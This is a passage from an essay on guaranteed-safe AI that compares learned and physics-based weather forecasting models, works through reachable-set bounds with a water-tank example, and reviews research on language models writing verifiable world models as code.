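The critics reasonably answer that people won't use a safe system once a much better one is available, so performance matters to assurance. How much it matters depends on how much performance is lost to the guarantee. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller works, the engineers can install the newest neural network every year, and the verified charger loses only the actions that can't be shown to be safe using the world model.

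That loss could still grow. Sutton admires how AlphaZero sacrifices pieces for positional advantages that may take a long time to pay off. A gatekeeper that enforced the rules of chess would have allowed those sacrifices, but one that enforced the traditional advice about holding on to pieces would have blocked some of AlphaZero's best moves, and the loss would have grown as the program improved. Most world models outside games combine some exact laws with a lot of cautious judgement. Better controllers will find more good actions that the cautious parts can't show to be safe, so the verified system will fall further behind unless somebody makes the model more precise.

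Whether customers then abandon it depends partly on the law. Airlines can't fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, even if it is faster, and Dalrymple and colleagues want regulators to treat powerful AI the same way. Without such a rule, the critics are probably right about most consumer products, including battery chargers.

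## Learned weather models against physical ones

Weather forecasting is the best-measured comparison between an explicit world model and learned ones. For decades, forecasters have relied on computer models written from the laws of physics. Neural networks trained on past weather now make the same forecasts, and both can be scored against the actual weather. The networks do better on most average scores, as one would expect from Sutton's lesson. But the results are more mixed in the rare conditions that a safety guarantee depends on.

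### How a physical forecast works

*Numerical weather prediction* starts from equations for how air moves, warms, cools and carries water. Nobody can solve them exactly for the whole atmosphere, so a computer divides the air into a grid of boxes and calculates how each box changes over a short time step.

Heat carried by the wind is a simple example. If the wind blows at speed $u$ in the direction $x$, and $Q$ is the heating from sunshine and other sources, the temperature $T$ obeys

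$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = -u\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x} + Q$$

On a grid with boxes of width $\Delta x$ and time steps of length $\Delta t$, one simple version of this is

$$T_i^{\text{new}} = T_i - \frac{u\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\,(T_i - T_{i-1}) + Q\,\Delta t$$

where $T_{i-1}$ is the temperature of the next box upwind. Suppose the boxes are 9 km wide, the wind blows at 10 metres a second, each step lasts 450 seconds and there is no heating. The fraction is then 0.5, so a box at 20 °C next to an upwind box at 18 °C cools to 19 °C in seven and a half minutes. A real model does more elaborate sums of this kind for wind, pressure and humidity too, all over the globe.

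The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), that many meteorologists consider the best in the world. Its grid spacing is 9 km (ECMWF, 2025), but the rising air in a thundercloud may be only a kilometre or two across, so it fits inside a single grid box. Modellers therefore add *parameterisations*, formulas that estimate the average effect of clouds, turbulence and other small-scale processes on each box. A physical weather model thus combines well-tested laws with rougher approximations that people have tuned.

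The model also needs a starting state. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and weather stations measure only part of the atmosphere, and all of them make errors. *Data assimilation* combines their measurements with a recent short forecast, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. For a single temperature, the rule is

$$T_{\text{analysis}} = T_{\text{forecast}} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_o^2}\,(T_{\text{observed}} - T_{\text{forecast}})$$

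where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 20 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 22 °C with a typical error of half a degree, the best estimate is 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6 °C. Weather centres do this for the whole atmosphere at once, and they call the result an *analysis*.

Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast runs. Centres therefore also run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 10 of 50 members produce rain, the forecaster might put the chance of rain at 20 per cent. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, describes ECMWF's system in 2022. One high-resolution run, called HRES, used the 9 km grid and covered ten days, while a 50-member ensemble used an 18 km grid and covered fifteen days.

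### How a learned forecaster is trained

Most learned models train on a *reanalysis*, a reconstructed record of past weather. To make one, a centre takes a single version of its physical model and reruns data assimilation over several decades of old observations. The usual choice is ECMWF's ERA5. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the standard design as

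$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{NN}_\theta(\mathbf{x}(t))$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of the global atmosphere, $\Delta t$ is often 6 to 24 hours, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training changes the weights until the network's output is as close as possible to the next state in about forty years of reanalysis. For a ten-day forecast, the computer repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as input. People choose the variables, the grid and the type of network, but they don't give it an equation for the wind.

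They also choose how to score it, and that choice strongly affects forecasts of extremes. Suppose today's weather leaves a three-in-four chance of 32 °C tomorrow and a one-in-four chance of 40 °C. A network trained to minimise its squared error will learn to output the weighted average, 34 °C. If the local record is 38 °C, the network won't forecast a record even on days when the risk of one is serious.

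Probabilistic networks avoid this by producing an ensemble. A common way to score an ensemble is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), where lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, $y$ is what happened, and a lower score is better. If the temperature reaches 40 °C, a forecast with the right odds scores 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, while the single figure of 34 °C scores 6. If it reaches 32 °C, the scores are 0.5 and 2, so the forecast with the right odds scores better in both cases.

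### How far learned models have overtaken physical ones

Few people expected weather forecasting from data alone to work. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that skilful forecasts would need about $10^{30}$ years of training data.

The early successes, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, were deterministic models, which give a single forecast. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared these two with HRES over land in 2020. GraphCast predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. Both predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. Learned models of this generation run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun,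 Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind followed GraphCast with GenCast, which produces ensembles.

ECMWF then built a learned model, AIFS. It put a single-forecast version into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS typically reduces errors in medium-range forecasts by 5 to 15 per cent compared with the physical system. Its rain forecasts are about 10 per cent better, which gives half a day to a day of extra warning. The November 2024 upgrade to the physical system improved its medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent. For the upper-air ensemble, that was the largest gain from any single upgrade since 2011. Switching to the learned model thus gained at least as much as the best physical upgrade in over a decade. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for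 Alpine energy, also puts AIFS at about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than the physical system.

ECMWF (2026) reports that the second version of AIFS, which became operational on 12 May 2026, also beats the newest physical model at forecasting waves and snow cover. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that the learned wave forecasts had errors about 10 per cent lower than the physical ones, a gain of roughly one day.

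The US weather agency, NOAA, deployed its own learned models in December 2025. The saving in computing is clearer than the gain in accuracy. A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3 per cent of the computing that NOAA's physical model needs, though TechSpot notes that such figures leave out the energy used in training. NOAA's learned ensemble has 31 members and uses 9 per cent of the computing that the physical ensemble needs. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes the two ensembles as comparable in skill, but insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that in early results the learned ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours.

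Tropical cyclones had been a weak point. A model has to cover a large part of the globe to predict a storm's path, but a physical model also needs a very fine grid to predict its strength, and no centre has the computing power for both at once. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe a learned model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that predicts both well. They trained it on about 20 terabytes of global analyses and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Five days ahead, its average error in a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble. Three days ahead, its wind-speed error was 3.75 knots smaller than that of NOAA's specialised regional model. Alet and colleagues equate that improvement with ten years of progress in physical models. The US National Hurricane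 Center began using WeatherNext Cyclones' forecasts during the 2025 season.

Weather forecasting fits Sutton's pattern, even though its explicit models are much better than Cyc's. Meteorologists know the equations, have tested them for decades and can use large amounts of computing power to solve them, yet general learning methods still produced better forecasts on average. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI therefore can't assume that a learned model will perform worse than an explicit one just because scientists understand the domain well.

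### Forecasting records

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for extreme weather. They took the highest temperature in ERA5 for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the learned models had trained. They then identified every moment in 2020 when the temperature over land exceeded that figure, which gave 162,751 heat records, and did the same for cold and wind.

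HRES beat all the tested learned models on these records at nearly all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to HRES's use of physical principles, which still hold in unprecedented weather.

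Part of the shortfall may come from averaging, because Zhang and colleagues tested only deterministic models. In the example above, a network that outputs 34 °C never forecasts a record, whereas a single physical run produces 40 °C on about a quarter of such days. The physical model therefore forecasts the right number of records, though not always on the right days. Zhang and colleagues partly allowed for this by raising and lowering every forecast to see whether any adjustment would separate record days from ordinary ones, and HRES still did better. They expected probabilistic networks to have similar trouble because they train on the same data.

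This expectation now looks wrong for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared whole ensembles of forecasts over land in 2022, testing an operational version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They also tested a version of the physical ensemble corrected with a simple statistical formula, which they fitted to two years of its past forecasts.

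| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 17% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The physical ensemble's forecasts were overconfident and too cool, and it forecast only about two records for every three that occurred. With the correction, it missed far fewer records but gave many false alarms. Both learned ensembles forecast about the right number of records.

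For example, when the temperature in London passed 40 °C on 19 July 2022, every member of the physical ensemble had forecast too low a temperature both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles had still given substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

The ranking depends on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained about 796,000 record-breaking cases for 2022. ERA5 contained about 623,000, and the two had only 317,000 in common. Against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physical ensemble was better at predicting records at some times of day. To resolve the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned models again did better. They still missed 50 to 52 per cent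 of the station records entirely, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physical ensemble.

The study covers one year and one variable, and it doesn't claim that learned models can extrapolate without limit. But it undermines the general claim that physical models are safer in extreme heat.

### Storms that the network has never seen

When a place breaks a weather record, a learned model may already have trained on similar weather elsewhere. London first reached forty degrees in 2022, but the ERA5 training data includes many such days in Spain. To test what happens when an event has no precedent anywhere in the data, Sun and colleagues removed the strongest storms from the training set of FourCastNet, a learned model.

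Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. One training set kept all the data. Another left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly the hurricanes of Category 3 and above. A control set left out the same number of moments at random but kept the strong storms. Two more sets left out strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure falls below 970 hectopascals.

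The networks trained without any strong tropical storms predicted ordinary weather as well as the others, and the storms' paths about as well. But the central pressure of their predicted storms barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable, so an emergency planner would have prepared for a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one.

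The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one basin did much better there, because they had trained on similar storms elsewhere. The networks had also trained on plenty of equally deep storms from cooler latitudes, but those didn't help, because different physics drives them. Learned models therefore seem able to predict an event in a new place if they have seen the same mechanism produce one elsewhere, but not to predict a stronger event from weaker ones. The extreme rain in Dubai in 2024 fits this account. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* treats it as an example of such a transfer, and Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted it well, although Dubai had no precedent for it.

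This would also explain why Wessel and colleagues got good results on heat while FourCastNet failed on storms. Their heat records were local, and most of those temperatures had probably occurred somewhere else. However, FourCastNet is an early deterministic model, and nobody has repeated the storm experiment on the newest probabilistic models.

Tests on real cyclones show that learned models are steadily improving but still have some faults. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better than physical models overall but worse on the rare storms that turn sharply. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested newer models on the storms of 2025. The best of them, a Google DeepMind model called FGN, predicted the storm's position more accurately than ECMWF's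 physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones. It still predicted winds that were too weak at short and medium range, and the spread of its forecasts didn't match their errors. WeatherNext Cyclones improves on this by training directly on observed storms. This helps where strong storms are rare in the data, but it can't provide examples of storms stronger than any on record.

### Good scores without the right physics

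Even a learned model with full training data may break physical laws that a physical model respects. In a mature cyclone, the pull of low pressure towards the centre roughly balances the outward effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the wind speed, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the Earth's rotation. If the wind is 60 metres a second at 50 km from the centre, $Z$ has to rise by seven to eight metres per kilometre outwards. Sun and colleagues checked this balance in Category 5 storms. It held in ERA5 but failed in FourCastNet's forecasts within about 200 km of the centre, a fault that a better average score would not have revealed. The forecasts that failed included those from networks that had trained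 on every storm.

ECMWF had a similar experience with AIFS. The first version distorted the large tropical circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks further north and south. The second version fixed this, but the fix did not directly improve the scores.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, and in physical models, tiny disturbances grow very fast because errors in small, rapid motions spread to large ones. They also trained networks to run backwards and predict past weather from present weather. These had useful skill 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the ordinary version. Predicting that far back should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information, and a physical model run backwards soon becomes unstable.

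Their explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast motions, so a network can learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather without reproducing the errors they cause. They tested this on the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. The one-hour version, whose steps leave out less of the fast motion, came closest to showing a butterfly effect. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

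So the unphysical behaviour may partly explain the good scores. That is fine for a forecaster who wants to know whether it will rain on Thursday, but not for an engineer who wants to know how badly a forecast could go wrong. The usual way to find out is to change the starting state slightly and see how far the results spread. For very small changes, a learned model would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

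### What learned models still take from physical ones

Learned forecasters don't solve physical equations when they run, but their training data, ERA5, comes partly from a model that does. That model has a grid of about 31 km and parameterises small-scale processes. Brooks would count the decades people spent on it as part of the human work behind a learned forecaster. A network can still beat the physical model because assimilation corrects the training data with real observations.

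Most learned weather models also depend on physical models for their starting states, and would soon have none if weather services stopped running physical models altogether. WeatherNext Cyclones, like most of its rivals, begins each forecast from an ECMWF analysis. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some of AIFS's Arctic scores fell when a new version of the physical system changed those starting states. Adapting AIFS to data from the new version reduced the drop.

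Researchers are trying to remove this dependence, and Wessel and colleagues note that the first models that forecast directly from observations have appeared. A group at ECMWF has trained networks to predict future satellite and station measurements from past ones, without a reanalysis. Aardvark, a system developed mainly at Cambridge, makes forecasts from raw observations but still depends on a reanalysis for training, because its developers trained it on ERA5. Working without a reanalysis is hard because observations are patchy, and a reanalysis fills the gaps with physically reasonable values. Alet and colleagues report that systems that forecast directly from observations had not yet reached the best operational standard for tropical cyclones, but they expect future progress to require such systems.

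If these systems succeed, the critics' case will be stronger, because a learned model could then outperform the physical one without relying on it. At present, learned models are more accurate on average than physical models but still depend heavily on them.

Other developers combine the two approaches. Google's NeuralGCM solves the physical equations for the large-scale motion of the air, the part of a physical model that people understand best, and uses a neural network for the part they understand least, the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes. Its public version has a coarse grid and doesn't forecast temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues could test it only on temperatures higher up.

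*WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of learned, physical and hybrid models, cites another method, which pulls the large-scale pattern in ECMWF's physical model towards the AIFS forecast while the physical equations still produce the finer detail. NOAA pools its learned and physical ensembles, and insideHPC reports that the combination consistently beat either one alone in initial tests.

Combining learned and physical weather models works because they make different mistakes. When Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of physical and statistical models that US hurricane forecasters use, position errors fell by 28 per cent on average and wind-speed errors by 6 per cent. At long lead times, the existing average still predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone.

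### Neither kind of model gives a bound

None of these scores establishes a limit that the weather will never exceed, which a guarantee like the battery's requires. The battery's proof needed such a limit for air temperature, and even the engineers' revised figure of 38 °C would have been too low for a van parked in the open in London on 19 July 2022.

Suppose the engineers took the limit from a forecast instead, using the hottest member of the ensemble each day. The physical ensemble would have given them a false limit in roughly two out of five cases of record heat, and the learned ensembles in about one in ten to one in five. This wouldn't work even with a perfect ensemble. If the real temperature behaves like one more draw alongside $N$ members, the chance that it comes out hottest is

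$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

With 50 members that is about 2 per cent, or seven days a year at a single site. With 1,000 members, which WeatherNext Cyclones can produce, it is about one day every three years. More computation makes the failures rarer, but an ensemble is only a sample of the possible weather, so the actual weather can still fall outside its range.

Physical laws alone therefore don't make a model a sound overapproximation. Physical models' grids introduce errors, their parameterisations can be wrong in either direction, and ECMWF's ensemble was too narrow on hot days. In principle, someone could prove a limit on each of these errors and carry it through the forecast. But the atmosphere amplifies small errors, so after a week or two the limits would probably include nearly all the weather possible for the season. A fixed limit based on local records, with a generous margin, might be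 just as useful and much easier to check.

For guaranteed-safe AI, a calibrated probability may be a better aim than a firm limit on the weather. Learned ensembles look stronger here. Their probabilities for record heat in 2022 were roughly right on average, and a proof could use such probabilities to estimate how often an assumption fails. But that would mean trusting a track record, and the networks trained without strong storms also had a good track record before they failed on their first Category 5 storm.

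The critics are therefore right, at least about forecasting, that learned models overtake physical ones, and the physical models offered no guarantee to make up for their lower accuracy. Proponents keep a smaller advantage, because meteorologists can inspect a physical model and separate the laws that will hold in a stronger storm from the approximations that may not. Nobody can yet do that with a network's weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model side by side. A power company could then switch to a more cautious plan when the two forecasts differed widely, which would be useful even though neither came with a proof.

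## Can AI write explicit world models that are accurate enough?

Forecasters judge a weather model mainly by its average error. A world model used for a guarantee must allow for everything that will happen, but rule out enough other outcomes to leave the AI system some useful actions. Neither kind of weather model meets the first condition. Ammann expects AI systems to help experts write models that meet both. Several research groups have already had language models write world models as programs, but they have tested these programs mostly on games, where predictions can be checked against the game.

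### A tank with an uncertain inflow

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres of water. An AI system controls a pump that can remove up to 20 litres a minute, and the operators want the volume to stay between 100 and 900 litres. Nobody can predict the inflow exactly, but the engineers claim that it is always between 8 and 12 litres a minute. If $V_t$ is the volume at minute $t$ and $u_t$ is the pumping rate, then

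$$V_t + 8 - u_t \;\le\; V_{t+1} \;\le\; V_t + 12 - u_t$$

The tank starts at 500 litres, and the AI system proposes to switch the pump off while electricity is expensive. The volume could be from 508 to 512 litres after one minute, and from 516 to 524 after two. These ranges are called *reachable sets*. After $n$ minutes, the set runs from $500 + 8n$ to $500 + 12n$, and the verifier only has to check its two ends. The pump can stay off for 33 minutes, when the volume is at most 896 litres, but not for 34, when it could reach 908.

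A less confident engineer would allow a wider range of inflows.

| Inflow the model allows (litres a minute) | Possible volume after 20 minutes with the pump off | Longest time the pump can safely stay off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 660 to 740 litres | 33 minutes |
| 4 to 20 | 580 to 900 litres | 20 minutes |
| 0 to 40 | 500 to 1,300 litres | None |

In the last row, the inflow might exceed what the pump can remove. Even with the pump at full speed, the volume could pass 900 litres after 20 minutes, so nobody could prove any plan safe for longer than that.

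If the real inflow stays between 8 and 12 litres a minute, all three models are sound, and the wider ranges only rule out more actions. A range that is too narrow is worse. If the engineers took their figures from a dry summer, a storm might bring in 16 litres a minute. After 33 minutes with the pump off, the tank would have received 528 litres and overflowed, even though the proof contained no mistake.

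Soundness can be stated for a single step. Let $x$ be the complete physical state of the tank, the pipes and the weather, and let $x'$ be any state that could follow it a minute later. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the volume in the tank, and $G(v, u)$ the range of volumes that the model allows after $v$ at pumping rate $u$. The model is sound if, for every such $x$, $x'$ and $u$,

$$\alpha(x') \in G(\alpha(x), u)$$

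If this holds for each minute, it holds for any number of minutes, because each real step stays inside the set that the verifier computed from the previous set. Dalrymple and colleagues use a probabilistic version of this condition to define a sound abstraction, and level 4 of their world-model ladder requires proving the condition from physical law. For the tank, such a proof might show that the inlet pipe can't carry more than 40 litres a minute. That limit is certain, but the table shows that no lasting plan is provably safe under it.

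The reachable set grows faster in some systems than in others. If each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by $a$ and adds $w$, the width of the set follows

$$\text{width}_{t+1} = a \cdot \text{width}_t + w$$

The battery loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute, so $a$ is 0.9, and its unexplained heating adds 1 degree of uncertainty per minute, so $w$ is 1. If the air temperature and the charging plan are known, the set of possible temperatures never grows wider than 10 degrees. For the tank, $a$ is 1 and $w$ is 4, so the set of possible volumes is 240 litres wide after an hour. If $a$ were 1.1 and $w$ were 1, the width would reach about 1,160 after fifty steps, and uncertainty about the weather grows more like this. A controller that reads a gauge can start again from a narrow set at each reading, provided that nothing irreversible happens between readings.

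### What a small error rate adds up to

Engineers can rarely prove a useful range from physics. They may still have good reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, puts the chance that a property proved over 1,000 or 10,000 steps holds in reality at no less than

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 90.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9999^{10000} \approx 36.8\%$$

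In one-minute steps, those periods are about 17 hours and a week.

Multiplying the chances assumes that $\epsilon$ still applies at each step given that the model has been right so far. If the engineers know only the overall chance of an error in each minute, they have to use the weaker bound $1 - n\epsilon$, which is 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and zero after 10,000. Real errors often come in clusters, for example during a stormy afternoon, and then the chance of an error-free week is higher than either bound.

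The engineers also have to find out what $\epsilon$ is. If the model is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ each time, the chance that it passes $N$ independent checks in a row is $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon N}$. After $N$ checks without an error, they can therefore claim with confidence $1-\delta$ that

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, derives a bound of the same form for part of a game model. To claim an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 at 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need about 30,000 correct predictions, which would take three weeks of watching the tank. For 99 per cent safety over 10,000 minutes, they would need an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, which would take nearly six years without an error.

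This works only if conditions during the checks match conditions in use. For example, three weeks of checks in May might not include a storm. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar problem with road-testing self-driving cars. Once human drivers get used to the cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and a good record would then no longer show that the cars are safe.

The AI system can also change the conditions. A planner chooses whichever plan looks best in the model, and a mistake in the model can make a bad plan look best. The system may then spend much more time than its testers did in the states the model gets wrong.

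### WorldCoder and PoE-World

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes the system that Ammann cited, in which a language model writes a Python program based on an agent's own experience. The program had to explain what had happened so far and make optimistic predictions about the reward the agent could still get. In grid worlds (simple games on a board of squares) and planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could move to a new environment by editing its code.

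WorldCoder's finished program runs without the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the language model builds a simulation in WorldCoder, whereas in most similar systems it does the simulating itself. Because the simulation is a program, people can read it and a verifier can work with it. But *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out that WorldCoder assumes a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result. A deterministic model would give the tank a single inflow, so it couldn't be a sound overapproximation of the real tank.

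Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, allowed for uncertainty. They split the world model into hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". Each program $i$ gives a probability to every possible next observation $o'$ given the history $h$, and the model combines them:

$$p(o' \mid h) \propto \prod_i p_i(o' \mid h)^{\theta_i}$$

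The weight $\theta_i$ shows how far to trust program $i$. An optimiser sets the weights to fit the recorded play, and the system deletes programs with low weights.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues had a language model write world models as code for two Atari games, the type of environment that ARIA had suggested for prototypes. The language model received less than a minute of recorded play for each game. For Montezuma's Revenge, which is a hard game, it wrote more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100, and its world model let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game.

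PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly for 31 per cent of new frames of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. It correctly predicted 76 per cent of the individual attributes of moving objects. That accuracy was enough for a planner to succeed in five of nine attempts.

How PoE-World compares with reinforcement learning depends on the game. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses no world model, never scored in Montezuma's Revenge in 20 million steps of practice. In Pong it needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World, but it eventually won by an average of 17 points in games to 21, whereas PoE-World lost by 12. The Pong result fits Sutton's account that knowledge helps early and practice wins later. Learned world models can make strange mistakes too. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that even after training on almost 100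 hours of play, the neural world model Diamond sometimes predicted that a player would walk through a wall.

They also say their model tends to overapproximate the possible futures. The method adds some noise to every small program's prediction so that no outcome has zero probability. A verifier would then have to consider every outcome, as if the tank could have any inflow at all. To rule out physically impossible scenes, the system also learns some hard constraints. Without them, the planner succeeded in only two of nine attempts, although the predictions were almost as accurate. Nobody has proved that the constraints exclude only impossible scenes, so the model isn't sound in the sense that a guarantee requires.

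PoE-World also depended on human work. It can't read the screen, so it relies on separate software that lists the objects in each frame. That software was unreliable, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt it by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### Turning rulebooks into code

Many human activities have written rules, which a language model can use as a starting point for a world model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games in plain English and records of five games played at random. Four of the games were new, so the model can't have seen code for them. The model wrote a program for each game, and the researchers' software turned every recorded move into a test. When a program failed a test, the model received the error message and tried again, until the program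 passed every test or the model ran out of attempts.

They then checked the programs on 10,000 new moves. The programs were correct for the five games without hidden information, including backgammon and a variant of chess, and a planner that used them played about as well as one that used the real game code. Results varied more for the five games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, where the model also had to write a function that guesses what might be hidden.

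| Game | Tests of new moves passed | Tests of hidden-information guesses passed | Average calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

In all of these except gin rummy, the programs had passed every test during writing. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that gin rummy's long scoring procedure was too intricate to learn from so few examples. The language model still failed on gin rummy after using all 500 of its allowed calls, so more computation didn't help, at least in that form. A model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, might well succeed.

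These scores were good enough for playing the games. In nine of the ten games, the programs combined with a planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. But the bargaining game's error rate of 1.7 per cent is very high for a guarantee. If errors were independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row correctly would be $0.983^{40}$, or about 50 per cent.

In a harder version of the task, Lehrach and colleagues never showed the language model the hidden information, even after a game ended. The bargaining program still passed every test while the model was writing it, but its guesses passed only 67 per cent of new tests. For gin rummy, the figure was below 10 per cent. Doctors often face the same problem, because they never learn some of the causes of a patient's condition.

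Other groups have language models write planning-domain models, which list what must be true before each action and what changes after it. For example, a robot might be able to pick up a cup only if its gripper is empty, and afterwards the gripper holds the cup. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) groups these with program code as models that people can inspect, replay and verify independently. Learned models tend to be more faithful but harder to verify. The main drawback the survey identifies is that developers need a new program for each environment.

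That cost would matter less if developers could reuse the program. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that one world model can serve many AI systems, and that a general method of producing world models would be valuable even if each model were narrow. Reuse is plausible for a power grid, which controllers from several companies might have to manage, but less so for a single household.

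### Models that pass their tests and are still wrong

In all this work, the developers accept or reject a program by running it on a sample of recorded events. Aguilar Martín asked whether passing this test shows that the program is good enough to plan with. It did for small games with complete rules, but not for a small war game to which Aguilar Martín had added a tiebreak comparing the two sides' remaining material when the move limit was reached. The tiebreak decided 2.5 per cent of random games but roughly half of those between competent players.

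When the written rules left out the tiebreak, GPT-5.4 could produce a program that predicted every sampled move correctly and was more than 98 per cent accurate on the positions its own planner reached. But the few positions it got wrong were the ones that decided games. A planner with this gap in its model won only 40.4 per cent of 4,800 games against a planner that used the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both used the true rules.

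Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a rule that the tests might miss:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - r)^N$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the rule comes up in a random game, and $N$ is the number of test games. The play cost is how much the missing rule lowers the win rate, about 9 percentage points here. Testers would miss the tiebreak 88 per cent of the time with 5 test games and 8 per cent of the time with 100. But if a rule comes up only once in 10,000 games, they would miss it 99 per cent of the time even with 100 test games. A rule that leads to a rare disaster would be similarly easy to miss, and missing it would do far more harm than losing a game.

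GPT-5.4 and a smaller version wrote down the rules they were given but never worked out the missing one, even with more examples chosen to show it. PoE-World did learn rules from recorded play alone, so language models can sometimes do this. Still, the finding suggests that they are better at translating written rules than at discovering unwritten ones. If so, a draft model of a hospital would be reliable about published procedures but weak on staff practices that nobody has written down.

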